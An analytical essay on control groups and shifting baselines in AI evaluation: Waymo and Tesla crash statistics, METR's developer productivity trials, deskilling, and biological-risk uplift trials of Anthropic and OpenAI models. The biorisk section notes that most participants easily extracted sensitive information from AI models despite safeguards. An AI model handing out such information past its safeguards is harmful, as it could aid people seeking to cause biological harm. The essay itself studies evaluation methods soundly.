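Driverless car companies have to report events that are much more minor than those human drivers have to report. Under a federal order that took effect in 2021, the companies reported any contact that might have caused damage, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Human drivers often do not report even a badly dented door. Comparing all reported crashes would be meaningless, so Waymo concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments, which are recorded in similar ways for driverless and human-driven cars.

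Defining an injury crash still required judgement. Waymo at first left out crashes in which someone claimed an injury of unknown severity. It began counting them in October 2024, in an update that it partly credits to two outside readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse. That change added a few crashes to Waymo's total. The same update introduced the weighting by location, which had a much larger effect in the opposite direction.

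The reporting rules also changed during the study. Since June 2025, a company no longer has to report some minor crashes without injuries if the damage is under $1,000, unless its own car struck something. No records of human drivers' crashes follow that rule, so Waymo stopped publishing a comparison for property damage.

### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, accounted for unreported crashes by removing trivial crashes from the driverless total rather than adding estimated crashes to the human total. In the institute's study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) point out that Waymo's correction assumes that the crashes human drivers don't report resemble the minor ones that driverless car companies report. They read the description of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked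 whether "a reasonable person" would have reported it to the police.

Removing duplicates, incidents on private property and events that were not really crashes left 736 crashes involving several companies' cars. Only 22% were judged likely to have reached the police. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 900,509 police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is a reduction of 68%, with an interval of roughly 60% to 76% that accounts only for chance. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

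The check has limits. The mileage came from Waymo, companies wrote the crash descriptions, and the coders knew they were reading about driverless cars. Two of the three researchers had also worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for studies of this kind. But even if the coders were too lenient and should have counted twice as many of Waymo's crashes, the reduction would still be 37%.

The results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash. IIHS also used the average for the whole urban area, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense districts where its taxis operate. Police records in California miss many crashes that cause only property damage, which makes human drivers there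 look safer than they are. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but its taxis had driven only about 555,000 miles there, enough for two or three crashes at the average human rate.

Insurance claims provide a comparison that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results as 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among human drivers generally. Because many people drive older cars with fewer safety features than Waymo's, the study also compared Waymo with human drivers of recent models only. The reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

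Another objection is that taxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to get hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injury crashes, so empty seats probably don't account for much of the result.

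*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, so it doesn't need mileage data. If driverless cars are especially good at avoiding intersection crashes, those crashes should make up a smaller share of their total than they do for human drivers. The differences it finds are in the same direction as Waymo's results. This method covers every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether the overall crash rate is higher or lower, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

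It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare against. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which suits a comparison with existing traffic. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an Uber needs a comparison with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) attempted one using data on Uber trips in San Francisco, but at the time Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles in its pilot there. Waymo says that no public source yet gives crashes and mileage for professional drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

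None of this evidence extends to driverless cars in general. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo published enough mileage for IIHS to calculate a crash rate. The IIHS sample also contains 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, which shut down its driverless programme after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

### Tesla and the national average

Tesla's best-known safety comparison uses a much cruder control. Its Vehicle Safety Report compares the average distance between crashes for cars using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, with a figure for all American driving. Tesla counts a crash if Autopilot was on within five seconds of the impact and an airbag or similar restraint deployed. The national figure comes from police-reported crashes, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag, so the two figures measure different outcomes.

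People also use Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose that human drivers have one crash per million miles on freeways and four on city streets, and drive half their miles on each. Their overall rate is 2.5. If Autopilot makes no difference but 90% of its miles are on freeways, its rate will be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4, or 1.3, and it will appear to prevent nearly half of all crashes.

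When the transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for road type and drivers' ages, most of Autopilot's apparent advantage over Teslas driven without it disappeared. Tesla did not publish the mileage needed to make these adjustments directly, so he had to take them from other sources. Autopilot also requires a driver who stays alert and takes over when necessary, so its crash record reflects the driver and the computer together, on roads where the driver chose to switch the system on.

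Waymo advises against national benchmarks, since human crash rates differ widely between cities. Its benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. It also recommends crashes per mile over Tesla's measure, miles per crash, which can mislead. An increase of 250,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate when the starting point is 250,000, but cuts it by only a quarter when the starting point is 750,000.

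### Changes during the study

Human drivers are a fairly stable comparison group. National road deaths fell from 1.33 per 100 million miles in 2022 to 1.26 in 2023, a drop of about 5%. Waymo's data files from 2025 have "2022benchmark" in their names, and its website still cites the same benchmark papers, so the control seems to be historical, but Waymo (2026) describes it as human driving "over the same period". Using an old benchmark matters little at present. If the human rate of injury crashes has fallen by 20% since 2022, Waymo's reduction would be 78% instead of 82%. The benchmark's age will matter more as people replace old cars with ones that brake automatically.

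The treatment changes faster than the control because Waymo repeatedly updates its software and hardware. It pools the results of every version. Its total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so more than a third of all its miles come from the first half of 2026, and the average mainly reflects recent versions. But a pooled average can hide a bad update. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes over its first ten million miles, it would cause about seven extra crashes, and the overall reduction would fall from 82.1% to about 81.5%. Waymo relies on separate tests before release to catch such problems.

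The places also change, as Waymo added Atlanta to its analysis in June 2026 and its taxis are moving into other areas. Across its five cities, Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark varies from 1.95 to 6.71. Most of the variation in its percentage reductions, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, therefore comes from the benchmark. Waymo could expect a smaller percentage reduction in a city where people already drive safely, even if its taxis performed just as well. The results do not cover freeways or snow, where its taxis might perform differently.

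### What the record can show about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a very large fleet takes years to measure them. Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If its true rate is λ deaths per mile, the probability of such a clean record is

P(no deaths) = e^(−λn)

This falls to 5% when λn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The upper 95% bound on the death rate is therefore about 3/n, a result that statisticians call the rule of three. To show a rate below the national 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet needs

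n = 3 / (1.26 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 240 million miles

without a single death. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports up to the end of 2024. Waymo had then driven about 50 million miles, so the upper bound was 6 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly five times the national rate. The same arithmetic makes it hard to learn much about catastrophic AI risk from the absence of a catastrophe.

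Even a very safe fleet can easily fail this test. If Waymo's true death rate were one-fifth of the national rate, its fleet would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 240 million miles, and each death would raise the distance required to pass.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.26 per 100 million | Upper 95% bound after 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 million | 1.1 per 100 million |
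| 1 | 380 million | 1.7 per 100 million |
| 2 | 500 million | 2.3 per 100 million |
| 3 | 620 million | 2.9 per 100 million |

Waymo does not publish deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. It counts them with serious injuries and reports three such crashes in total, so at most three were fatal, unless it is still waiting for a police report. At least one probably was, because in January 2025 a speeding car hit stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The crash was clearly not Waymo's fault, but the human benchmark also counts crashes in which the driver was blameless. On these figures, Waymo has not yet shown that its death rate is below the national one.

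The national rate is also only a rough benchmark. It covers freeways and country roads that Waymo's figures leave out, and it counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. A proper test would need a local benchmark for fatal crashes, built the same way as the one for injuries.

The better evidence on deaths is indirect. Waymo has had three crashes with serious injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58. Serious injuries are a surrogate for deaths, as tumour shrinkage is for survival, but a closer one, because the same kinds of collision cause both injuries and deaths. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A fleet with this record probably kills people less often than human drivers do, although a rare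 software fault that has not yet caused a serious injury could still cause deaths.

Direct evidence may arrive soon. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace its total would reach 380 million early in 2027. If only one person had died by then, the upper bound on its death rate would fall just below the national rate. With a second death, Waymo would need 500 million miles to reach the same result.

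## Software developers: when nobody will work without AI

Waymo can use human drivers as a control group because almost everyone still drives without a computer. But many software developers no longer want to work without AI, even in a paid experiment. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, completed a randomised trial with developers in early 2025. It began a second trial with newer tools that August, but concluded that the results were unreliable.

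### The first trial

METR recruited 16 developers with long experience of large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Every developer therefore worked both with and without AI on the same project over the same weeks, which gave the trial a concurrent control.

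Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The size of the slowdown depends on how it is averaged. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the 246 tasks. The 19% is an average of proportional changes, so a short task counts as much as a long one. Measured in total hours, the slowdown was 24% after correcting for a chance imbalance between the two sets of tasks, and 34% before. Nobody did the same task with and without AI, so the trial can't show which tasks AI helped with. Lijo calculates that it could have helped on between 3% and 82% of them.

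### The second trial

The second trial included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. In February, METR (2026) reported results for more than 800 tasks.

| | Developers | Change in time when AI was available | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
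| Second trial, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The change from 19% longer to 18% shorter is probably too large to be due to chance alone. The ratio of working time with AI to working time without it was 0.69 times as large in the second trial as in the first, with an interval of about 0.50 to 0.95 if the two estimates are independent. But this is a historical comparison. Six of the original developers did not return, the tasks were different, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR thinks AI probably helps developers more than it did in early 2025, largely because participants said so, but it regards the second trial as very weak evidence of how much more.

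The main problem was that developers would have to do about half of their tasks without AI. More of them than before refused to take part on those terms, and the lower pay probably contributed. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI.

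Some developers submitted tasks but left some unfinished when they were not allowed to use AI. One finished none of their no-AI tasks. If people abandon the slowest tasks, the no-AI group looks faster than it should.

Developers also found it hard to record their time when they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. For example, a developer might spend 10 minutes giving instructions, let the agent run for an hour, and then spend 20 minutes checking the result. The task took either 30 or 90 minutes, depending on whether the agent's hour counts.

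### How withheld tasks bias the estimate

Randomisation balances only the tasks that enter the trial. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on 70 of them and by 60% on the other 30, so the average saving is 21.5%. If the developer withholds all 30 from the trial, it will measure a saving of 5%, and collecting more tasks of the same kind won't correct the error. If only four in ten such developers withhold those tasks and the others submit everything, the trial will measure about 16%.

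The same arithmetic shows how far the new developers' 4% could be from the truth. Let w be the withheld tasks' share of the time that all the work would take by hand, and g the saving from AI on those tasks. Then

overall saving = (1 − w) × 4% + w × g

| Withheld share of working time | Saving of 25% on withheld tasks | Saving of 50% | Saving of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 9% | 11% |
| 20% | 8% | 13% | 18% |
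| 30% | 10% | 18% | 25% |

METR can't calculate w or g, because developers did not record the tasks they withheld. The withheld share of hours could be large even if they withheld few tasks. Suppose a developer submits nine tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and withholds one that would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. The withheld task accounts for 20 of the 38 hours. If AI saved 4% of the time on the submitted tasks, it would cut the total to 19.3 hours, a saving of 49%.

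However, a developer without AI might never have spent 20 hours on that task. AI changes which tasks people choose, so without it the developer might have done something else. In that case, AI did not save 18 hours of work.

METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound on the true effect, but that depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up. If their beliefs were unrelated to the actual savings, the tasks they withheld would be no different on average from the others, and withholding them would not bias the estimate. Developers in the first trial were badly wrong about the average effect, although they may still have known which tasks AI helped with most. Developers' refusal to work without AI is not strong evidence that it saves them time, just as women's reluctance to risk ordinary chemotherapy was not evidence that transplants worked.

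### Old completion times

Since February, METR has worked mostly with other kinds of evidence, including surveys, company data and tests of AI systems working alone. These tests don't require anyone to give up AI, but they measure what a system can do by itself rather than how much it helps people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they test are also getting harder to measure.

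Researchers could estimate the effect on people by comparing completion times for today's AI-assisted work with historical controls, taken either from before developers had AI or from the no-AI half of the first trial. These controls fail condition 1, a stable natural history, because projects and developers' skills have changed. They also fail condition 4, similar subjects, because developers now take on different tasks.

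Developers' own forecasts could adjust for task difficulty. Suppose that in 2025, tasks without AI took 1.1 times as long as developers had forecast, and in 2026, tasks with AI take 0.8 times as long as the same developers forecast for working by hand. AI seems to save 27% of the time. But developers who rarely work by hand may lose their sense of how long it takes. If their forecasts are now 25% higher than they would have been in 2025 for the same tasks, the true saving is only 9%.

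Previously recorded human completion times are an uncertain baseline, even for a fixed set of tasks. METR rates AI systems by their "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a system can complete 50% of the time. It estimates the human time for each task by averaging successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that also counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

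### Asking developers

A cheaper method is to ask people how long their work would have taken without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. Their estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of what they produced were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2, depending on the wording of the question. METR expected this gap because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important.

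These answers fail condition 3, an objective endpoint, because the person who used the AI also judges the result and has to imagine doing the work without it. The first trial tested such judgements. Developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20% when it had added 19%, an error of 39 percentage points. METR knows of no other study that has compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

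That error can't simply be subtracted from later surveys. Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time, and subtracting 39 points leaves 28% less time, or 1.4 times the speed. But the first trial's error can also be expressed as a ratio, since tasks took about 1.5 times as long as developers believed (1.19 / 0.80). Dividing three by that ratio gives twice the speed. The survey also covered different people using much better tools, so their error could be larger or smaller than either figure.

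The survey also had trouble meeting condition 4. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer. Seven respondents put the gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

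AI companies use similar surveys in their safety assessments. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on one, citing the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers. METR's own *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws partly on employee surveys and about 15 interviews, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

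### Counting code

Companies can count what developers produce, which avoids asking for their opinions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates what this implies for researchers' output. If they used to spend half their time on code, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives

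output = √(code × other work)

so eight times the code means √8, or 2.8, times the output.

A line of code may not represent the same amount of work as before. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the gain in output to 2.1-fold. People also write programs they would not have bothered with before. Kwa still thinks the gain is probably more than twofold, though some colleagues at METR disagree. The pace of AI progress would rise by less because it also depends on computing power.

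Producing more code can create problems elsewhere. *Vibe Coding* (2026) summarises data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that measures software teams. Individual developers produced more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than output.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. Engineers who adopted two new AI agents in early 2026 merged about 24% more code changes than the researchers estimated they would have otherwise. But Microsoft's engineers had already been using GitHub Copilot, an older AI assistant, for several years, so the 24% measures the benefit of adding new AI tools to old ones. Treating it as the benefit of AI over no AI would break condition 6, which requires a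 clear definition of the alternative.

Adopters also differed from other engineers. For one of the two tools, the odds of trying it were about three times as high when many colleagues under the same senior manager used it as when none did. Busier engineers were also more likely to try it. A statistical model can adjust for earlier output and other recorded differences, but an engineer may also adopt a tool for a reason that isn't recorded, such as a suitable project that is about to start.

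### When exposure changes the control group

Even developers who agree to work without AI may no longer be a good control group, because using AI can change how well they work without it. The best-known evidence comes from a study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that points out possible polyps on the video. From then on, doctors used it or not depending on the date of the examination.

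The researchers compared the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate in procedures without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) between the earlier and later periods. A researcher who looked only at the later period would conclude that AI raised detection by 2.9 points, but detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than the earlier rate without AI. The two comparisons point in opposite directions because the rate without AI had changed, although either difference could be due to chance. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, suggested that earlier randomised trials might have overstated the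 benefit of AI if using it had already made the doctors worse at working without it.

The study is a before-and-after comparison, so the fall is open to the same doubts as any result with a historical control. Its tipping point is only 1.6 points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the effect, but other things changed too. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more adenomas. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it would be surprising if they had lost so much skill in three months. The researchers called for further studies.

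If developers also lose skill, trials will overstate the time that AI saves. Suppose a task takes 80 minutes with AI. Without it, the task would take 100 minutes for a developer who had never used AI and 110 for one who is out of practice. A trial with today's developers would measure a saving of 27%, while the saving compared with never having had AI is 20%. An employer deciding whether to cancel its AI subscriptions this month needs the first figure, but the second is better for judging how much AI has changed software development. Withheld tasks bias the estimate in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

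### Designing trials that people will join

Other researchers have run into the same difficulties. In 2026, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI's effect on human performance, in fields including education, cybersecurity and biosecurity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) summarises their concerns. Models change quickly, some participants are much better than others at using AI, and AI gets into settings meant to exclude it. Users' baselines also shift, so a group working without AI this year may perform differently from one last year.

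The document's 33 guidelines address several of these problems. Researchers should measure participants' skill with AI before assigning them to groups, and balance the groups on it. They should also check who uses AI, for example with activity logs or screen recordings, because people in the control group can easily open a chatbot. Control participants also do this in trials of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology.

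Suppose that AI cuts a task from 100 minutes to 70, and that 40% of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's average falls to 88 minutes, so AI appears to save about 20% of the time instead of 30%. If researchers learn from logs that 40% used AI, they can divide the 18-minute difference by the 60% who followed the rules and recover the actual saving of 30 minutes. They can't make this correction for tasks that developers withheld before the trial began.

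The guidelines also require a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI. METR's first trial would not have met this standard, because its confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.03. Even its headline result, a slowdown, was less certain than its publicity suggested.

METR is considering several other designs. It could pay more and run shorter trials, so that developers give up AI for only a few days. If it set the tasks itself, developers could not withhold the ones that suit AI best, but the result would apply to METR's tasks rather than to developers' ordinary work. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would have less reason to choose among tasks, but METR expects even more of them to refuse to take part.

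## Biological-risk trials and baselines fixed in the past

AI companies want to know whether their models could help people make biological weapons. They can't let anyone try to make one, so researchers run uplift trials on substitute tasks, such as writing a plan or doing harmless laboratory work. One group can use an AI system, and a control group has only ordinary internet resources. Uplift is the improvement caused by access to the AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for AI companies, quotes a definition that compares the AI with "status quo tools" such as internet search. But search engines now show AI-generated answers, so the status quo already includes some AI.

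Many of these trials are small. In one that Anthropic ran in 2025, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The control group used basic internet resources, and the others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte consultants graded the plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

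### Keeping AI out of the control group

Many of the developers METR approached refused to work without AI. In biology trials, the harder problem is that people who have agreed to do without AI can still encounter it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, told control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI Overview. Their platform logged every use of a model, but they could not rule out that someone had opened a chatbot outside it.

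Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, were stricter. They supplied the laptops, blocked AI systems on the laptops and the network, and let control participants read discussion forums but not post questions. Even so, 4 of the 76 control participants later said they had occasionally used AI for the study. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

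Blocking chatbots does not remove web pages written by AI systems, which can look like any other pages. This contamination is harder to correct than secret chatbot use, which researchers can adjust for if they can tell from logs how many people in the control group broke the rules, as in trials with developers.

If AI-written pages help everyone a little, there is no untreated group left to use for a correction. The trial then correctly measures how much the model adds to today's internet, but not how much it would add to an internet without AI.

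### Baselines fixed at 2021 and 2023

Some company policies call for a comparison with the past. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model as "High" for biological risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing such a model. OpenAI was still applying the framework in July 2026, when its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three new models as High.

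Anthropic uses 2023 as its baseline year because that is when it first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) repeats that date and explains that AI models were much less capable then. However, the card describes the control group in its main trial only as "internet-only" and gives no method for recreating the internet of 2023.

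The choice of date can matter a great deal. Suppose that novices attempt some difficult task with three sets of tools.

| Tools | Success rate | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 10% | 15 points |
| Today's public tools, including AI | 20% | 5 points |
| The new model | 25% | |

The 15 points are the better measure of how much more dangerous the world has become since 2021. With a fixed-date baseline, a company can't make its new model look safer by comparing it with its own earlier releases or a competitor's. If every company measured only what its model added to public tools, nobody would be responsible for the ten points that had already accumulated.

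The 5 points are more useful for deciding whether to release this model, because novices would still succeed 20% of the time if the company withheld it. Using a fixed baseline can also lead to precautions that achieve little. A new model that only matched today's public tools would show an uplift of 10 points over 2021, but restricting it would hardly affect someone who could use those tools instead.

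That argument assumes the public tools are available to someone with bad intentions. Companies put safeguards on many of them, so the 20% depends on how well those safeguards work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from AI models despite the safeguards.

The 2021 baseline is also hard to measure, because researchers have to reconstruct it or rely on old results. Even if they could restore the internet of 2021, they would be testing today's people. Some may have learned biology from a chatbot, and others may have become worse at searching without one, much as the Polish doctors may have lost skill at finding adenomas. Better databases and videos may also account for some of the ten points, in which case comparing against a 2021 baseline would overstate AI's effect.

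Fixing the baseline date does not settle how much uplift is too much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's policy, points out that the High threshold does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with its threshold for novel weapons. Read very literally, it would cover many existing models, because they already make skilled teams more productive. The company expects to revise it.

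### How risk can rise in small steps

Suppose a company releases any model that adds less than 6 points to the success rate people achieve with public tools. Its first model raises the rate from 10% to 15%, an uplift of 5 points, so the company releases it. That model is now one of the public tools, and the next one raises the rate from 15% to 20%. After five such releases the rate is 35%, although no model added more than 5 points. If the baseline were fixed at 10%, the second model would have failed the same test, because its uplift would have been 10 points.

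Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect" in its reports on two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On one set of biology questions, it compared each model mainly with its predecessors, so it did not treat the results as strong evidence that a model was below the danger threshold.

A rising baseline can also make a threshold expressed as a ratio impossible to meet. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, the internet group scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) points out that this would require a score of 125%, which is impossible unless the scale goes above 100%. Once a control group scores more than 20 out of 100, no model can meet a fivefold threshold, however dangerous it is.

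### The Mythos Preview trials

The April 2026 card includes historical comparisons even though it reports a controlled trial. Anthropic asked PhD biologists without weapons expertise to write a complete laboratory protocol in 16 working hours. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Model | People using it | Control group | Time limit | Average critical failures with the model |
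|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 4 days | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6, listed once for both models | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 6, listed once for both models | 3 days | 4.3 |

Mythos Preview also attempted the task alone five times and averaged 4.0 failures. Anthropic reports that people using the model did significantly better than the control group, and better on average than those using Opus 4.6.

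The Opus 4.6 group almost certainly finished before the Mythos Preview group began, so the comparison between the two models is a historical one. Anthropic published the 6.6 figure for Opus 4.6 in early February, along with results from a control group that also had three days. It first made Mythos Preview available to its own staff on 24 February.

It is unclear whether the six control participants came from the February trial or were new. They are a historical control for Mythos Preview if they came from February, and a later control for Opus 4.6 if they were new. The internet probably changed little in those weeks, so the larger worry is chance variation in who took part. One participant with six fewer failures than usual would lower the control group's average by one failure.

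The time limit matters more for comparisons with older trials. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5, a control group given four days scored higher than an earlier one given two. Anthropic therefore compared each model with its own control group. People using Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668, which was 1.97 times their control group's score and implies a control score of about 0.34. People using the older Opus 4 averaged 0.498, which was 1.82 times their control group's score and implies a control score of about 0.27.

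Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important warning. Against the older control group, the ratio for Opus 4.5 would have been about 2.4, so whether the model crossed that line depended on the choice of control. Anthropic was right to use the newer group, because the older one had half as many days. But in February 2026 Anthropic also changed the average score it reported for the same Opus 4.5 participants to 0.61, without explaining the change beside the new figure.

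Anthropic also changed the threshold for critical failures. It had originally considered an average below 4.5 an important signal, but in February it lowered the figure to 1.8 after consulting experts. Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, above both thresholds. Two months later, Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold but not the new one. There is a good argument for the stricter threshold, since a single critical failure ruins the procedure. Still, fixing the baseline at 2023 offers limited protection if a company can move the threshold.

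### A study with no control group

In a separate study with no control group, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to ten biologists and asked each for a detailed plan for a biological catastrophe. The company would have considered the model notably capable if at least one plan had been credible and the model had contributed substantially to it, with results distinguishable from those of earlier models. No plan met that standard, and the graders found the overall results consistent with earlier models.

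A single-arm design could work here if such biologists never produced a credible plan without AI. One success would then be strong evidence that the AI helped, just as a tumour shrinking after treatment is strong evidence for a drug if such tumours never shrink untreated. Ten failures would be much weaker evidence of safety. If each person's chance of success is q, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − q)^10, which stays above 5% until q reaches 26%, so ten failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as one in four.

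The comparison with earlier models adds little reassurance, because a new model can perform much like the last one and still provide a large uplift over having no AI. In a related trial that Anthropic reported in February, people with AI scored about twice as high as an internet-only group, but scores did not differ significantly between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

### When old control data can be pooled

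With only six people in the control group, it is tempting to add the eleven from the Opus 4.5 trial. The standard error of the difference between two groups is

SE = σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where σ is the standard deviation of individual results and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. If σ is 2 failures, comparing twelve people with six gives a standard error of 1.0. With seventeen controls it falls to 0.75, so the confidence interval is a quarter narrower.

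Pooling is safe if the old and new control participants are exchangeable. This means that their results would follow a similar distribution after researchers adjust for recorded differences between them (Chiam, König and Posch, 2025, *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials using External Controls*). In an uplift trial, the two groups would need the same task, grading, time limit and kind of recruit, and access to a similar internet.

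Statisticians have developed methods called dynamic borrowing, which give old data less weight when they differ from new data. In the simplest, test-then-pool, researchers test whether the old and new control groups differ significantly and combine them if they do not. A Bayesian alternative starts with a mixture of two assumptions, one based on the old results and one deliberately vague. If the new controls' results differ from the old ones, the analysis gives more weight to the vague assumption and relies mostly on the new data.

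These methods reduce the damage from drift but can't eliminate it. Suppose a model gives no help, and the old control group had more failures on average than today's controls would. The table gives the probability of wrongly concluding that the model helps. It uses the group sizes above, a known standard deviation of 2 and a test designed to make this error 2.5% of the time.

| Extra failures among old controls | Six current controls only | Pool all seventeen | Test-then-pool |
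|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 14% | 11% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 73% | 12% |

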